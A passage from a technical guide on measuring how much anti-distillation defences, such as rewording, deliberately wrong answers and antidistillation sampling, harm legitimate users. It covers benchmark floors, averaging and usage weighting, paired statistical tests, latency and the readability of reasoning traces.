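A provider would struggle to keep false alarms rare by flagging only the most obvious copiers. When Ngo and Chattopadhyay steered only some of the training answers, student accuracy hardly changed until the share exceeded half, and the damage became pronounced at 75%. The detector therefore has to catch most of a copier's requests. Lowering the detection threshold usually achieves this, but it also tends to flag more legitimate users.

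Heavy users are probably the most exposed to false alarms. *Let Them Steal* (2026) describes another triggered defence, which calculates a suspicion score partly from the number of queries in a session. In tests with simulated legitimate users, it produced no false alarms at a threshold of 0.6. The most demanding type of user was someone revising for an exam by asking a rapid series of questions about definitions. For this type, 95% of scores were at or below 0.57, compared with 0.48 for an ordinary set of benchmark questions. Real customers may vary more than simulated ones, so the small gap between 0.57 and 0.6 is not very reassuring.

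f should be the share of legitimate requests that trigger the defence, not the share of customers who do. If 0.1% of customers are wrongly flagged but they send 2% of all legitimate requests, f is 2%. If the defence has a DC of 0.10 when triggered, the average DC is 0.002, twenty times the 0.0001 you would get by counting customers.

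## Comparing and averaging across benchmarks

DC divides each loss by the undefended score, so a tester can compare and average losses from different benchmarks. But the division treats 0 as the lowest possible score, which is wrong for some benchmarks. It also makes the same number of lost answers look smaller when the teacher had a higher undefended score.

### Scores that don't start at zero

A benchmark's floor is the lowest score a model can realistically get. MT-Bench scores start at 1, so even a useless answer gets a tenth of the top mark. On a multiple-choice test with four options, random guessing scores about 25%.

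Suppose a defence lowers a teacher's score on a four-option test from 85% to 60%. The ordinary DC is 25/85, or 0.29. But the teacher could only fall 60 points before it was guessing, and it has lost 25 of them. If S is the undefended score and S' the defended score, the corrected formula is:

corrected DC = (S − S') / (S − floor)

This gives 25/60, or 0.42. If the teacher picks an answer at random whenever it can't solve a question, the corrected figure is the fraction of the questions it could solve that it no longer can. A score of 85% then means that it can solve 80% of the questions and gets a quarter of the rest right by chance. A score of 60% means that it can solve about 47%, a loss of 42%. Without the correction, even a defence that made the teacher answer every question at random would have a DC of only 0.71.

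The correction matters most when the undefended score is close to the floor. On MT-Bench, it raises the DC for 30% wrong answers only from 0.046 to 0.052, because the teacher's score of 8.44 is far above the floor of 1. For a teacher that scores 40% on a four-option test, where the floor is 25%, it multiplies DC by 2.7.

A defended teacher can also score below the floor. If it deliberately picks wrong options and gets 10%, the corrected DC is 75/60, or 1.25. A tester should keep this value, because a customer who trusts those answers is worse off than one who guesses. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) similarly rescales each benchmark so that a weaker reference model scores 0 and a stronger one scores 1, and keeps results outside that range. It also warns that combined scores are only comparable when the reference scores are the same. DC has the same limitation because its reference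 is the undefended teacher, so a DC of 0.10 represents a different loss in accuracy for a strong teacher than for a weak one.

### Scores close to the maximum

With the lightest rewording, the teacher solved 147 of the 164 HumanEval+ problems, down from 162, a drop of 9.1 percentage points. DC is only 0.093, but the number of failures rose from 2 to 17.

If a teacher that solved only 82 problems had also lost 15, its DC would be 0.18, twice as high. Its failures would have risen from 82 to 97, an increase of less than a fifth. DC therefore makes the loss look worse for the weaker teacher, while the growth in errors makes it look worse for the stronger one. The better figure depends on what customers do with the answers:

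- **Loss of score (DC)** suits customers who notice a failure and ask again. If each new attempt is equally likely to succeed, they need 162/147 times as many requests for each working program, or about 10% more.
- **Percentage points** suit a provider that wants to know how many requests will go wrong. A drop of 9.1 points means 91 more faulty programs for every 1,000 requests, provided that customers' problems resemble those in the benchmark.
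- **Growth in errors** suits customers who use the answers without checking each one. They may accept one faulty program in 82 but need a different way of working when about one in ten is faulty.

Growth in errors is unreliable when the undefended teacher rarely fails. With one original failure instead of two, the same 17 failures would be a 17-fold increase instead of an 8.5-fold one. The tester should therefore report both counts with the ratio.

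### Four averages for one defence

The choice of average matters most for removing reasoning, which had a DC of 0.839 on MATH-500, 0.074 on HumanEval+ and 0.021 on MT-Bench. The MATH-500 value is probably too high because of faulty answer extraction, but it still shows how the averaging rules differ.

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Mean of the three DCs | 0.311 |
| DC of the summed scores, with MT-Bench multiplied by 10 | 0.286 |
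| Mean weighted by use: 40% code, 10% maths, 50% chat | 0.124 |
| Worst benchmark | 0.839 |

The equal weights in Jiang's average give competition mathematics a third of the total even if hardly any customers need it.

The tester gets 0.286 by adding up the teacher's scores before dividing. The undefended total is 78.4 + 98.8 + 84.4, or 261.6, and the defended total is about 186.7. This method gives more weight to benchmarks on which the undefended teacher scores highly, for no good reason. The result also depends on the scales. If the tester leaves MT-Bench on its scale of 1 to 10, it adds very little to the totals and DC rises to 0.395.

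The weighted mean estimates the loss for an average request, so it is the most useful of the four to a provider adding up the harm across its customers. It is less useful to a company that sells mathematics tutoring, which would face the loss of 0.839. The worst benchmark shows that some customers may suffer far more than the average. But a tester who adds more benchmarks will tend to find a worse result, partly by chance.

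### The dispute over averaging ratios

Computer engineers argued about the same problem in the 1980s. To compare machines, they timed several programs on each one and divided each time by a reference machine's time for the same program. Fleming and Wallace (1986), in *How not to lie with statistics*, argued that the ordinary (arithmetic) mean of such ratios leads to mistaken conclusions. They recommended the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n ratios.

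Some of their figures show why. Processor X runs two programs in 20 and 40 units of time, and processor Y takes 10 and 80. With X as the reference, Y's ratios are 0.5 and 2. Their arithmetic mean is 1.25, so Y looks 25% slower. With Y as the reference, X's ratios are 2 and 0.5, so X looks 25% slower. The geometric mean is 1 in both cases.

Smith (1988), in *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number*, replied that the geometric mean is consistent but "consistently wrong". Users care about how long the whole job takes. Smith gave the first program a weight of 0.6 and the second 0.4, which makes the average time 28 units on X and 38 on Y. Yet the geometric means are 26.4 and 23.0, so Y looks faster although it is slower. Smith advised adding up the weighted times before dividing by the reference machine's total. The weights should represent each program's share of the real workload.

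Fleming and Wallace's objection is weaker for DC because the undefended teacher is the only sensible reference. Smith's advice is more useful. With weights of 40% code, 10% maths and 50% chat, removing the reasoning lowers the teacher's weighted score from 89.6 to 79.1, so DC is 0.116. This is close to the weighted mean of 0.124 because the undefended scores on the three benchmarks are fairly similar.

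Smith's method works best when every benchmark counts successes and failures, since the result is then the proportional drop in successful requests. It is harder to justify for MT-Bench, where a score of 8 out of 10 doesn't mean that 80% of the answers succeeded. When an average includes both kinds of benchmark, the weighted mean of the DCs is a reasonable compromise. It counts the loss of a tenth of the score as equally serious on every benchmark, a judgement that readers can easily see and dispute.

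The geometric mean has other drawbacks here. When applied to the share of its score that the teacher keeps on each benchmark, it gives a DC of 0.47 for removing reasoning. If the defended teacher scored 0 on one benchmark, the overall DC would be 1, regardless of its scores on the others. For most of Jiang's defences, though, the choice of mean makes little difference. With 30% wrong answers, DC is 0.103 using the geometric mean and 0.098 using the arithmetic mean.

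Researchers still disagree about which mean to use for language models' benchmark scores. *How not to Lie with a Benchmark* (2021) recalculated the overall scores on public leaderboards using other means. *ATLAS* (2026), a benchmark for work with long texts, uses the harmonic mean, which is the number of scores divided by the sum of their reciprocals. This heavily penalises a model that is very weak in one area. In the paper's example, a model scores 90, 90 and 30, and the arithmetic mean is 70.0. The paper gives the harmonic mean as 50.6, but its formula gives 54.0. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) uses the arithmetic mean for seven benchmark scores and the geometric mean for energy, so that benchmarks with long answers don't dominate the energy average.

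The type of mean hardly affected the rankings in these two 2026 papers. When *ATLAS* switched to the arithmetic or geometric mean, none of its 26 models moved more than three places. Rankings of defences may be less stable, because a strong model tends to do well on most tasks, whereas a defence can ruin one kind of answer and leave another unchanged. The weight given to each task can therefore decide which defence looks better.

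### When the weights reverse the ranking

On Jiang's plain average, full rewording (strength 1.0) harms users less than making 30% of the answers wrong, with a DC of 0.070 against 0.098. But full rewording does more damage to code, so for customers whose requests are 70% code, 10% maths and 20% chat, its weighted DC is 0.093, compared with 0.041 for wrong answers. With maths fixed at 10%, full rewording becomes the more harmful defence when code exceeds about a third of requests.

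Providers publish some usage data that a tester can use to choose benchmark weights. Anthropic's June 2026 *Economic Index* report classifies conversations in Claude's chat service and in Cowork, a tool for longer office tasks, by what Claude produced. Explanations made up 17% of conversations, documents and reports 15%, guidance 11%, and code and technical work about a sixth.

Anthropic's March 2026 *Economic Index* report gives a much higher figure for Claude.ai, 35% in February. The report matches conversations to the tasks of different occupations, and 35% is the share for computer and mathematical occupations. The difference in classification probably explains much of the gap. For example, if a programmer asks why a program crashes, the June method may classify the conversation as an explanation and the March method as a computing task.

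United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* reports that only 4.2% of ChatGPT messages in June 2025 concerned programming. OpenAI's newer *Signals individual data* (2026) also leaves out a lot of code, because it covers accounts that individuals manage and excludes business accounts and Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. OpenAI warns that the data probably underrepresent technical use.

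The following table uses these shares as weights for HumanEval+. The first three rows assume that another 3% of requests are maths and treat the rest as chat, represented by MT-Bench. The last row is the code-heavy example above.

| Basis for the weights | Code | Full rewording | 30% wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT messages, June 2025 | 4.2% | 0.021 | 0.050 |
| Claude, by type of output | about 17% | 0.034 | 0.046 |
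| Claude.ai, by occupation | 35% | 0.053 | 0.040 |
| Code-heavy customers | 70% | 0.093 | 0.041 |

Weighting the benchmarks by Anthropic's two reports ranks the defences in opposite orders, so a provider could get either ranking from published data about its own customers. The reversal also depends on the doubtful HumanEval+ result for wrong answers, a DC of 0.012. If the deliberately wrong programs had failed as often as the wrong maths solutions, this DC would have been about 0.235. Wrong answers would then harm users more than full rewording on all three benchmarks, and no choice of weights could reverse the order.

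The average also depends on whether the provider weights by conversation or by token. In work-related Claude conversations, building an app uses more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, and an explanation uses about a fifth as many as the median. Weighting by token therefore makes one app conversation count at least 15 times as much as one explanation. Weighting by conversation is better for measuring how often users are harmed, while weighting by token is closer to what API customers pay for.

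Weights also go out of date. Between November 2025 and February 2026, coursework fell from 19% to 12% of Claude.ai conversations, partly because students in some countries were on holiday. Maths questions are typical of coursework, so the right weight for MATH-500 may change with the school year. Personal use rises from about 35% of Claude conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, so a sample should include conversations from both.

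If a defence alters answers only for suspected copiers, the benchmarks should be weighted to match the usage of customers it wrongly flags, who may send much more code than average.

### Choosing benchmarks

Weighting the benchmark scores well can't compensate for tasks that none of the benchmarks test. The three benchmarks in *DistillGuard* cover a narrower range of tasks than they seem to, since MT-Bench also includes mathematics and coding questions.

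A defence's DC can depend heavily on the choice of benchmarks. Truncation at 1,024 tokens had the lowest average DC in Jiang's tests, but that limit is only about 750 English words, so a customer who asked for a long report would lose most of it. Documents and reports are the second most common output in Anthropic's June data. On a benchmark of long documents, truncation could have one of the highest DCs of the defences Jiang tested.

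Images and other media are also missing. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) puts multimedia at 7.8% of individual ChatGPT messages and calls it the fastest-growing use. If a defence only changes text, a tester can leave out image generation but should still include questions about images, because the answers are text.

The largest gap is long agentic work, in which a model takes many steps and uses tools such as a web browser or code editor. Anthropic writes that Claude sessions "increasingly consist of long-running agentic tasks". Small losses at each step can add up. Suppose a task needs ten working programs, each as likely to succeed as a HumanEval+ problem. The undefended teacher would complete about 88% of such tasks, compared with about 33% under the lightest rewording. A DC of 0.093 for one program therefore becomes 0.62 for the whole task.

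This calculation assumes that failures are independent and that the model never repairs them. A model that tests its own programs could do better, but a mistake that affects later steps could do more harm. Users may also be less likely to catch mistakes along the way. The median Claude Code session that produces a blog post or article contains one human prompt, compared with 13 rounds in chat and Cowork. To measure the real loss, a tester has to run whole tasks with the defence on at every step.

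A benchmark also needs room for the score to fall. If the undefended teacher gets 30% on a four-option test, a defence can only take away 5 points before the score reaches the 25% expected from guessing, and chance could easily hide such a small loss. Very easy questions can also hide a loss, because a weakened teacher may still answer them all correctly. The best questions are ones that the undefended teacher usually gets right but a slightly weaker teacher would often miss.

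The tester should choose the benchmarks before seeing the results. Heiser's *Systems Benchmarking Crimes* criticises researchers who report selected parts of SPEC, a standard set of computer benchmarks, as if they were representative. Leaving out MATH-500 would have lowered Jiang's average DC for removing the reasoning from 0.311 to 0.048. Another version of Heiser's paper, *Benchmarking Crimes*, criticises reports that omit results for individual benchmarks or give only relative numbers. DC is a relative number, so the tester should report the original scores with it.

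### What to report

A comparison of defences should give each benchmark's undefended and defended scores, its floor and its DC, corrected for the floor if the floor is above 0. Where answers are either right or wrong, it should also give the number of failures with and without the defence. It should name the worst benchmark and report two averages of the DC, one with equal weights and one weighted by use, with the source and date of the usage weights. If the two averages rank the defences differently, it should report both rankings.

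For full rewording, the results would look like this:

| Benchmark | Floor | Undefended | Defended | Failures | DC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0 | 392 of 500 | 361 of 500 | 108 to 139 | 0.079 |
| HumanEval+ | 0 | 162 of 164 | 143 of 164 | 2 to 21 | 0.117 |
| MT-Bench | 1 | 8.44 | about 8.31 | not applicable | 0.017 (corrected) |

Distillation cost (DC) is worst on HumanEval+. The average DC is 0.071 with equal weights and 0.036 with weights of 17% code, 3% maths and 80% chat. The second set of weights is based on Anthropic's June 2026 report and an assumed share for maths.

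## Telling a real loss from chance

On HumanEval+ the undefended teacher solved 162 problems, so each problem lost adds 1/162, or about 0.006, to DC. The DC of 0.012 for making 30% of the answers wrong is therefore a loss of two problems. On MATH-500, each problem lost adds about 0.003.

A different set of 164 programming problems could easily have removed a two-problem difference, or doubled it. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger pool of similar questions. The standard error is the typical gap between the score on the sample and the score on the whole pool. For n right-or-wrong questions and a score of S, it is √(S(1 − S)/n). The undefended teacher's score of 78.4% on MATH-500 has a standard error of 1.8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score.

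Jiang used one random seed (42) and settings that make the computation repeatable. Anyone who reran the experiment should get the same figures, but those figures don't show how the defence would affect the other questions that customers send.

### The standard error of DC

DC is 1 − R, where R = S'/S is the defended score divided by the undefended one. Subtracting from 1 doesn't change the uncertainty, so DC has the same standard error as R. The variance, which is the square of the standard error, is approximately:

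Var(R) ≈ [Var(S') + R²Var(S) − 2R·Cov(S, S')] / S²

Deng, Knoblich and Lu (2018), in *Applying the Delta Method in Metric Analytics*, derive this formula for measuring percentage changes in online experiments. Its parts are:

- **Var(S')** is the uncertainty in the defended score.
- **R²Var(S)** is the uncertainty in the undefended score, scaled by R because an error in S changes the ratio by R times as much as the same error in S'.
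- **2R·Cov(S, S')** is the uncertainty that the two scores share. If the sample happens to contain many easy questions, both scores rise and their ratio hardly changes, so the formula subtracts this part.
- **S²** converts the result from a variance in score to a variance in the fraction of the score that the teacher keeps.

The covariance term is the reason to use a paired design, in which the tester scores the same questions with the defence off and on. If each run uses different questions, the covariance is 0 and the term subtracts nothing.

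### Truncation at 1,024 tokens

Truncation at 1,024 tokens lowered the teacher's MATH-500 score from 392 correct answers to about 376, a DC of 0.041. If the two scores came from independent samples, the standard error would be about 0.033 and the 95% interval would run from −0.02 to 0.11, so the loss could be due to chance.

But both scores come from the same 500 questions. Suppose that truncation only turned right answers wrong and never the reverse:

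| | Right with truncation | Wrong with truncation |
|---|---|---|
| **Right without it** | 376 | 16 |
| **Wrong without it** | 0 | 108 |

The standard error falls to about 0.010 and the interval to between 0.02 and 0.06, which excludes 0.

The 0 in this table is an assumption, because Jiang published only totals. It is plausible if the defence truncated stored answers, since cutting off the end of a wrong solution rarely makes it right. If the teacher wrote new answers for the defended run, some marks would also have changed by chance. If, for example, 26 answers went from right to wrong and 10 from wrong to right, DC would still be 0.041, but the standard error would be 0.015. Checking the assumption requires the mark for each question in both runs, matched by question number.

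When DC is small, its standard error is approximately (√c)/n, where c is the number of marks that changed in either direction and n is the number of answers that were right without the defence. For the table above, this gives (√16)/392 ≈ 0.010.

### Testing the changed marks

Questions with the same mark in both runs provide no evidence about whether the defence does harm. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses only the changed marks to test whether a modified model is worse than the original. If the modification did no harm overall, each changed mark is equally likely to have gone either way, like a coin toss. In that case, the chance that 16 out of 16 changed marks went from right to wrong is 1 in 65,536. The method is a one-sided version of McNemar's test, which dates from 1947.

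Two out of two would happen by chance 1 time in 4, so the HumanEval+ result for 30% wrong answers is no evidence of a loss. The smallest result that passes the usual 5% threshold is five out of five, which has a chance of 1 in 32. A DC below 5/162, or 0.031, therefore cannot pass this test on HumanEval+ with this teacher.

The test normally needs the marks for each question, and *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluation results, offers unpaired tests for cases where only total scores are public. For HumanEval+, though, Jiang's totals leave only three possibilities. The undefended teacher failed two problems, so at most two could have gone from wrong to right. The lightest rewording lowered the number solved by 15, so the changes were 15 against 0, 16 against 1 or 17 against 2. Even a split of 17 against 2 has a less than 1 in 2,000 probability of arising by chance, so the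 damage to code is real, at least for this teacher and this rewriting model.

### Resampling the questions

The bootstrap is a simpler way to get an interval, because the tester doesn't need the variance formula:

1. Draw 500 questions at random from the 500 in the benchmark, putting each one back after drawing it. Some questions will appear several times and others not at all.
2. Keep each question's two marks together and calculate DC for this new set.
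3. Repeat this 10,000 times and sort the results. The middle 95% of them form the interval.

For an average DC, each repetition resamples every benchmark separately and then averages the resulting DCs. When comparing defences, the tester should draw the same questions for all of them, as *Contrastive Decoding for Synthetic Data Generation in Low-Resource Language Modeling* (2025) does for training methods.

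An MT-Bench question and its follow-up must be counted as one unit, because a poor first answer can spoil the second. The benchmark therefore has 80 independent units, not 160. Miller found that ignoring such groups could make the standard error three times too small on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage.

Miller considers the usual formulas adequate when there are many questions, and the bootstrap unnecessary for simple averages. But Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that both the formulas and the bootstrap give intervals that are too narrow on small benchmarks. In their simulations with 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time.

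Both methods fail if no marks change, because every resample then gives exactly 0, which wrongly suggests certainty. This may have happened with truncation at 1,024 tokens, which had a DC of 0.000 on HumanEval+. An exact binomial calculation avoids the problem by showing that losing none of 162 solved problems is consistent with a true loss of up to 1.8%.

### Defences that choose words at random

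Antidistillation sampling, Product of Experts and style steering require running the teacher again, so some marks change by chance. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates this answer noise from question noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Averaging several answers to each question reduces only the answer noise.

Averaging many answers per question can help a lot because pairing has already removed much of the question noise. In Wang's example, two models each score about 50% on HumanEval. A paired comparison with one answer per question needs a difference of 8 percentage points to reach significance. Averaging many answers lowers this to between 2 and 4 points. On MATH-500, Wang found that question noise was typically less than half as large as answer noise.

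The tester should average the marks for each question and then resample the questions. Treating five answers to each of 500 questions as 2,500 independent results makes the error bar too small. Looking only at the spread between runs also makes it too small, because every run uses the same questions and the spread therefore leaves out the variation that comes from the choice of questions. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier answers, because doing so changes the model's behaviour and can shift its average score.

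It also helps to run the undefended teacher twice and calculate a DC between the runs, which should be close to 0. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, did this for methods that make models cheaper to run. On 220 prompts, the two unmodified runs differed by 0.05 points on a seven-point scale, well within the margin of error. A clear difference would have pointed to a fault in the experiment. Single answers were much less stable. On 40 hard mathematics and programming tasks, the model's two runs agreed on the outcome only 31 times.

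### Noise and bias from a judge

A judge model adds its own noise because it may score the same answer differently a second time. Kaplan had the judge rate a fifth of the answers twice, and the two ratings matched 86% of the time. The judge's inconsistency accounted for only 8% of the variance in the comparison, so most of the noise came from the answers.

Jiang doesn't report how much the MT-Bench scores varied between questions. If the difference between defended and undefended scores had a standard deviation of 1 point, the standard error of the mean difference over 80 questions would be 0.11 points, or 0.013 in DC. The published DC of 0.015 for full rewording would then be about one standard error from 0.

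Bias in the judge is a separate problem, because adding questions doesn't reduce it. A judge that scores every answer too low by the same amount barely changes DC. If it marked everything 0.36 points lower, the DC of 0.046 for 30% wrong answers would become 0.048. A preference for one style matters more. If Jiang's judge gave reworded answers an extra 0.1 points because they resembled its own writing, DC would be 0.012 too low, an error nearly as large as the published figure for full rewording.

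To check for this bias, a tester can have a judge from another model family score a sample of the answers and see whether the gap between the two judges' scores is the same for defended and undefended text. Running the undefended teacher twice can't reveal the bias, since both sets of answers have the same style. Kaplan used two further judges, one from another company, and both ranked the methods in the same order as the main judge. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) also cites work by Feng and colleagues on correcting for a judge's errors when certifying that a failure rate is below a limit.

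### Testing many defences

Jiang reports 27 DC values, for nine defences on three benchmarks. If all the defences were harmless and the tests were independent, there would be a 75% chance that at least one of the 27 values would be significant at the 5% level. The tests are not independent, because they share questions, but the risk of a false positive is still high.

Holm's correction deals with this by making the threshold stricter. The tester sorts the 27 p-values (the chance of a result at least this extreme if the defence did no harm) and compares the smallest with 0.05/27, or 0.0019. If it is below that, the next must be below 0.05/26, and so on until one fails. The harm to code from the lightest rewording passes even in the least favourable case. *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026), a study of multiple-choice tests, is a good example of how to report such results. It lists how many questions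 each method "broke" and "fixed", with McNemar's test and Holm's correction.

Ranking the defences requires even more comparisons, because nine defences form 36 pairs. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six models on 1,497 questions and concluded that claims about their ranking need both paired comparisons and a correction for multiple comparisons. In Jiang's table, the two milder rewordings have average DCs of 0.030 and 0.034, which are too close to rank without the marks for each question.

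A tester may also want a single verdict on one defence across several benchmarks. Kübler and colleagues suggest pooling the changed marks if the harm is likely to be general. If the harm may be limited to one kind of task, such as code when the defence is rewording, they test the benchmark with the strongest sign of a drop and use simulation to correct for choosing it that way.

### How many questions to use

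Suppose a provider wants to detect a DC of 0.02 on questions like those in MATH-500. With an undefended score of 78.4%, this is a drop of 1.57 percentage points. Miller's formula for the number of questions, with one answer per question in each run, simplifies to:

n = 7.85 × V / (drop in score)²

V is the variance of the difference between a question's two marks, which is roughly the share of marks that change. The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting the drop with a two-sided test at the 5% level. The drop as a fraction is 0.0157.

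| Situation | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| Paired, marks only go from right to wrong (1.6% change) | about 490 |
| Paired, 5% of marks change | about 1,590 |
| Paired, 10% of marks change | about 3,190 |
| Different questions in each run | about 11,100 |

MATH-500 is therefore just large enough in the best case. A pilot run can show how many marks are likely to change. When Kübler and colleagues reran an unmodified Llama model, on the same or different hardware and software, between 1.3 and 2.8% of its marks changed. With compressed versions of the same model, about 4 to 13% of marks changed.

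Kübler and colleagues also recommend dropping questions whose marks are unlikely to change, which let them cut one large benchmark almost in half. This saves computing time, but dropping questions that the teacher always gets right lowers the undefended score, which raises DC if the tester calculates it from the smaller set. The tester should still divide by the score on the full benchmark. The shortcut is unsuitable for defences that give deliberately wrong answers, because a provider that chooses at random which questions to get wrong will spoil easy questions as often as hard ones.

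### Showing that a defence does no meaningful harm

A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that a defence is harmless, because the test may have been too small to detect the harm. If the teacher with 30% wrong answers fails two HumanEval+ problems it used to solve and solves no new ones, the result is consistent with no real loss, but also with a true DC of nearly 0.04.

To claim that a defence does no meaningful harm to legitimate users, the provider has to choose the largest DC it would accept before running the test. The whole 90% confidence interval must then lie within that margin of 0 in either direction. This is an equivalence test, and Kaplan used one with a margin of 0.3 points on the seven-point scale. A provider that doesn't mind if the defence improves answers needs to check only that the upper end of the interval is below the margin.

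For truncation at 1,024 tokens, the 90% interval for the loss on MATH-500 runs from 0.024 to 0.057, again assuming that no answer changed from wrong to right. The defence fails with a margin of 0.02 or 0.05 and passes with a margin of 0.10. A provider that chose its margin after seeing these figures could decide whether the defence passed. The provider should base the margin on how much loss customers would tolerate, and apply it to each benchmark as well as to the average.

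The number of questions a provider needs depends on how close the true DC is to the margin. If the true DC is 0 and 5% of marks change by chance, the provider needs about 1,260 questions for an 80% chance of showing that DC is below 0.02. If the true DC is 0.01, it needs about 5,000.

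## Losses that benchmark scores miss

Distillation cost (DC) counts a correct answer as a full success even if it took three times as long or came with an unreadable explanation. It also leaves out the extra requests that customers send after a wrong answer, and the features that a provider removes to make copying harder. A tester has to measure each of these losses separately.

### Waiting time

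*The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) compares ADS with PoE, which the paper introduces. It focuses mainly on how much adaptive students still learn from defended answers, but also reports the teacher's accuracy, its generation time and the readability of its reasoning.

The teacher was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, an open reasoning model with 7 billion parameters. Both defences used Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, as the stand-in student. The test questions were 1,319 problems from GSM8K and 5,000 from MATH, the larger collection that MATH-500 comes from. The scores are averages over three seeds.

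| Benchmark | Teacher | Score | DC | Generation time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Undefended | 87.22% | – | 1.00 |
| GSM8K | ADS | 82.13% | 0.058 | 2.93 |
| GSM8K | PoE | 81.61% | 0.064 | 1.64 |
| MATH | Undefended | 61.78% | – | 1.00 |
| MATH | ADS | 61.16% | 0.010 | 3.85 |
| MATH | PoE | 60.07% | 0.028 | 2.33 |

ADS has the lower DC on both benchmarks, but it is much slower. On MATH, an answer that normally takes 20 seconds would take 77 seconds with ADS and 47 with PoE. A provider that looked only at DC would choose ADS and might not notice that its customers were waiting almost four times as long as normal.

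The differences in DC are also less certain than the differences in time. Allouah and colleagues chose settings that gave the two defences similar accuracy. On GSM8K, the gap between them is half a percentage point, less than one standard error. When the team generated new answers with slightly stronger settings for both defences, the order reversed, with a DC of 0.043 for PoE and 0.052 for ADS.

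ADS is slow because estimating the harm to a student takes extra computation for every token. PoE needs only the stand-in's ordinary word probabilities, which it combines with the teacher's:

probability of a token ∝ (teacher's probability)^(1 − γ) × (stand-in's probability)^γ

The setting γ controls how much influence the stand-in has. Suppose the teacher gives one token a probability of 90% and the only alternative 10%, while the stand-in gives each 50%. With γ at 0.65, the value used for GSM8K, the probability of the teacher's preferred token falls to about 68% at temperature 1. At this setting, the small stand-in influences the wording more than the teacher, which is the model the customer is paying for.

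The delay might be smaller for a commercial teacher. If generation time depended only on the number of parameters, adding a 3-billion-parameter stand-in to a 7-billion-parameter teacher would make responses take 1.43 times as long to generate, and the delay would be small with a much larger teacher. But the measured ratios for PoE are higher than 1.43 and vary between benchmarks, so a provider would have to time its own system.

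A smaller stand-in could also reduce the delay, but the provider would then have to adjust the defence again. When Allouah and colleagues switched to a stand-in with 1.5 billion parameters without changing the strength of ADS, the teacher's GSM8K score fell to 21.42%, a DC of 0.75. Reducing the strength brought the score back to 81.56%. The switch affected PoE less, and the teacher still scored 78.00% at PoE's original setting, a DC of 0.11.

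The limit on answer length may make the distillation cost measured for PoE too low, as it may have for truncation in Jiang's tests. The teacher could write at most 1,024 tokens before the test forced it to give a final answer. In one published example, the undefended teacher was still checking its work when it reached the limit, but with PoE, it finished in four short steps.

To measure the delay, a tester should send the same requests to both teachers on the same hardware, with a realistic number of other users. The tester should record how soon the first words appear and how quickly the rest follows, which matter to someone reading a chat reply, and the total time, which matters to a program that needs the complete answer. The slowest 5% of requests matter as well as the median, because an answer that arrives too late may be useless. If the provider adds hardware to avoid the delay, customers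 may pay higher prices instead.

### Readable reasoning

Accuracy scores also do not measure the quality of the reasoning trace. In the published example about empty aeroplane seats, the undefended teacher works out the answer, 24, several times in a chatty style. PoE reaches it in four numbered steps. The ADS trace repeats the word "raid" and restates the question without solving it.

Allouah and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to rate the traces from 1 to 5 for how easily a person could check them. A trace gets 5 if every step is identifiable, relevant to the problem and possible to verify. It gets 1 if repeated words, garbled text or irrelevant material leave nothing to check. They instructed the model to ignore length and style, and did not tell it which defence had produced each trace.

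PoE produced more high-scoring traces than ADS on both benchmarks, and its scores stayed much closer to the undefended teacher's. This fits PoE's design, since words to which both models assign high probability tend to form ordinary sentences.

The team compared the judge's ratings with human ratings of 30 traces, ten from each teacher, and found a weighted kappa of 0.76. This measure of agreement is 1 for identical ratings and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and this version penalises a two-point disagreement four times as heavily as a one-point one. The judge's ratings differed from the human ratings by an average of 0.40 points in either direction, and their mean was 0.13 points higher.

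This is good agreement, but ten traces per teacher are too few to show that the judge scored the defences without favouring any of them. If it had overrated PoE by 0.39 points and been right on average about the other two, the overall error would still have been 0.13. A larger human sample could give the error for each defence.

The clearest example of a loss that DC misses comes from a different defence, which rewrites the trace after the teacher has finished. Its developers, Ma and colleagues, reported that rewriting raised the teacher's GSM8K accuracy from 88.8% to 91.6%, a DC of −0.032. Allouah and colleagues then examined the 5,231 pairs of original and rewritten traces that Ma's team had released as training data. Rewriting had cut the median length from 240 words to 2, and almost 72% of the rewritten traces had five words or fewer. If customers received traces like these, the service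 would count as improved under DC even though the explanations had almost disappeared.

Trace length can't replace a quality score, however, because PoE often shortens traces by leaving out false starts and repeated checks, which may save the reader time. A tester should report both length and quality. A more direct test is to plant mistakes in some of each teacher's traces, then measure how many of them people find and how long they take.

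### Retries

A customer who notices a wrong answer can ask again. If each attempt is correct with probability p, independently of the others, a correct answer takes 1/p attempts on average. At p = 0.8, 100 attempts give about 80 correct answers, or one per 1.25 attempts.

On GSM8K, this formula gives 1.15 attempts for the undefended teacher, 1.22 for ADS and 1.23 for PoE. The defences therefore require 6 to 7% more requests. Each request also takes longer, and multiplying the two effects gives a generation time per correct answer of 3.1 times the undefended figure with ADS and 1.8 times with PoE. On MATH, the figures are 3.9 and 2.4.

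The formula gives too low an average when some questions are harder than others. Suppose the teacher answers half of a customer's questions correctly 90% of the time and the other half 50% of the time. The average success rate is 70%, so the formula gives 1.43 attempts. The true average is 1.56, because the hard questions take two attempts each and the easy ones 1.11.

The formula can also misestimate the effect of a defence. If the defence lowers the success rate on the hard questions from 50% to 40%, the formula predicts 8% more attempts, but the true increase is 16%. If the same ten-point drop affects only the easy questions, the true increase is 4%. If the teacher can never solve a question, retrying will not help.

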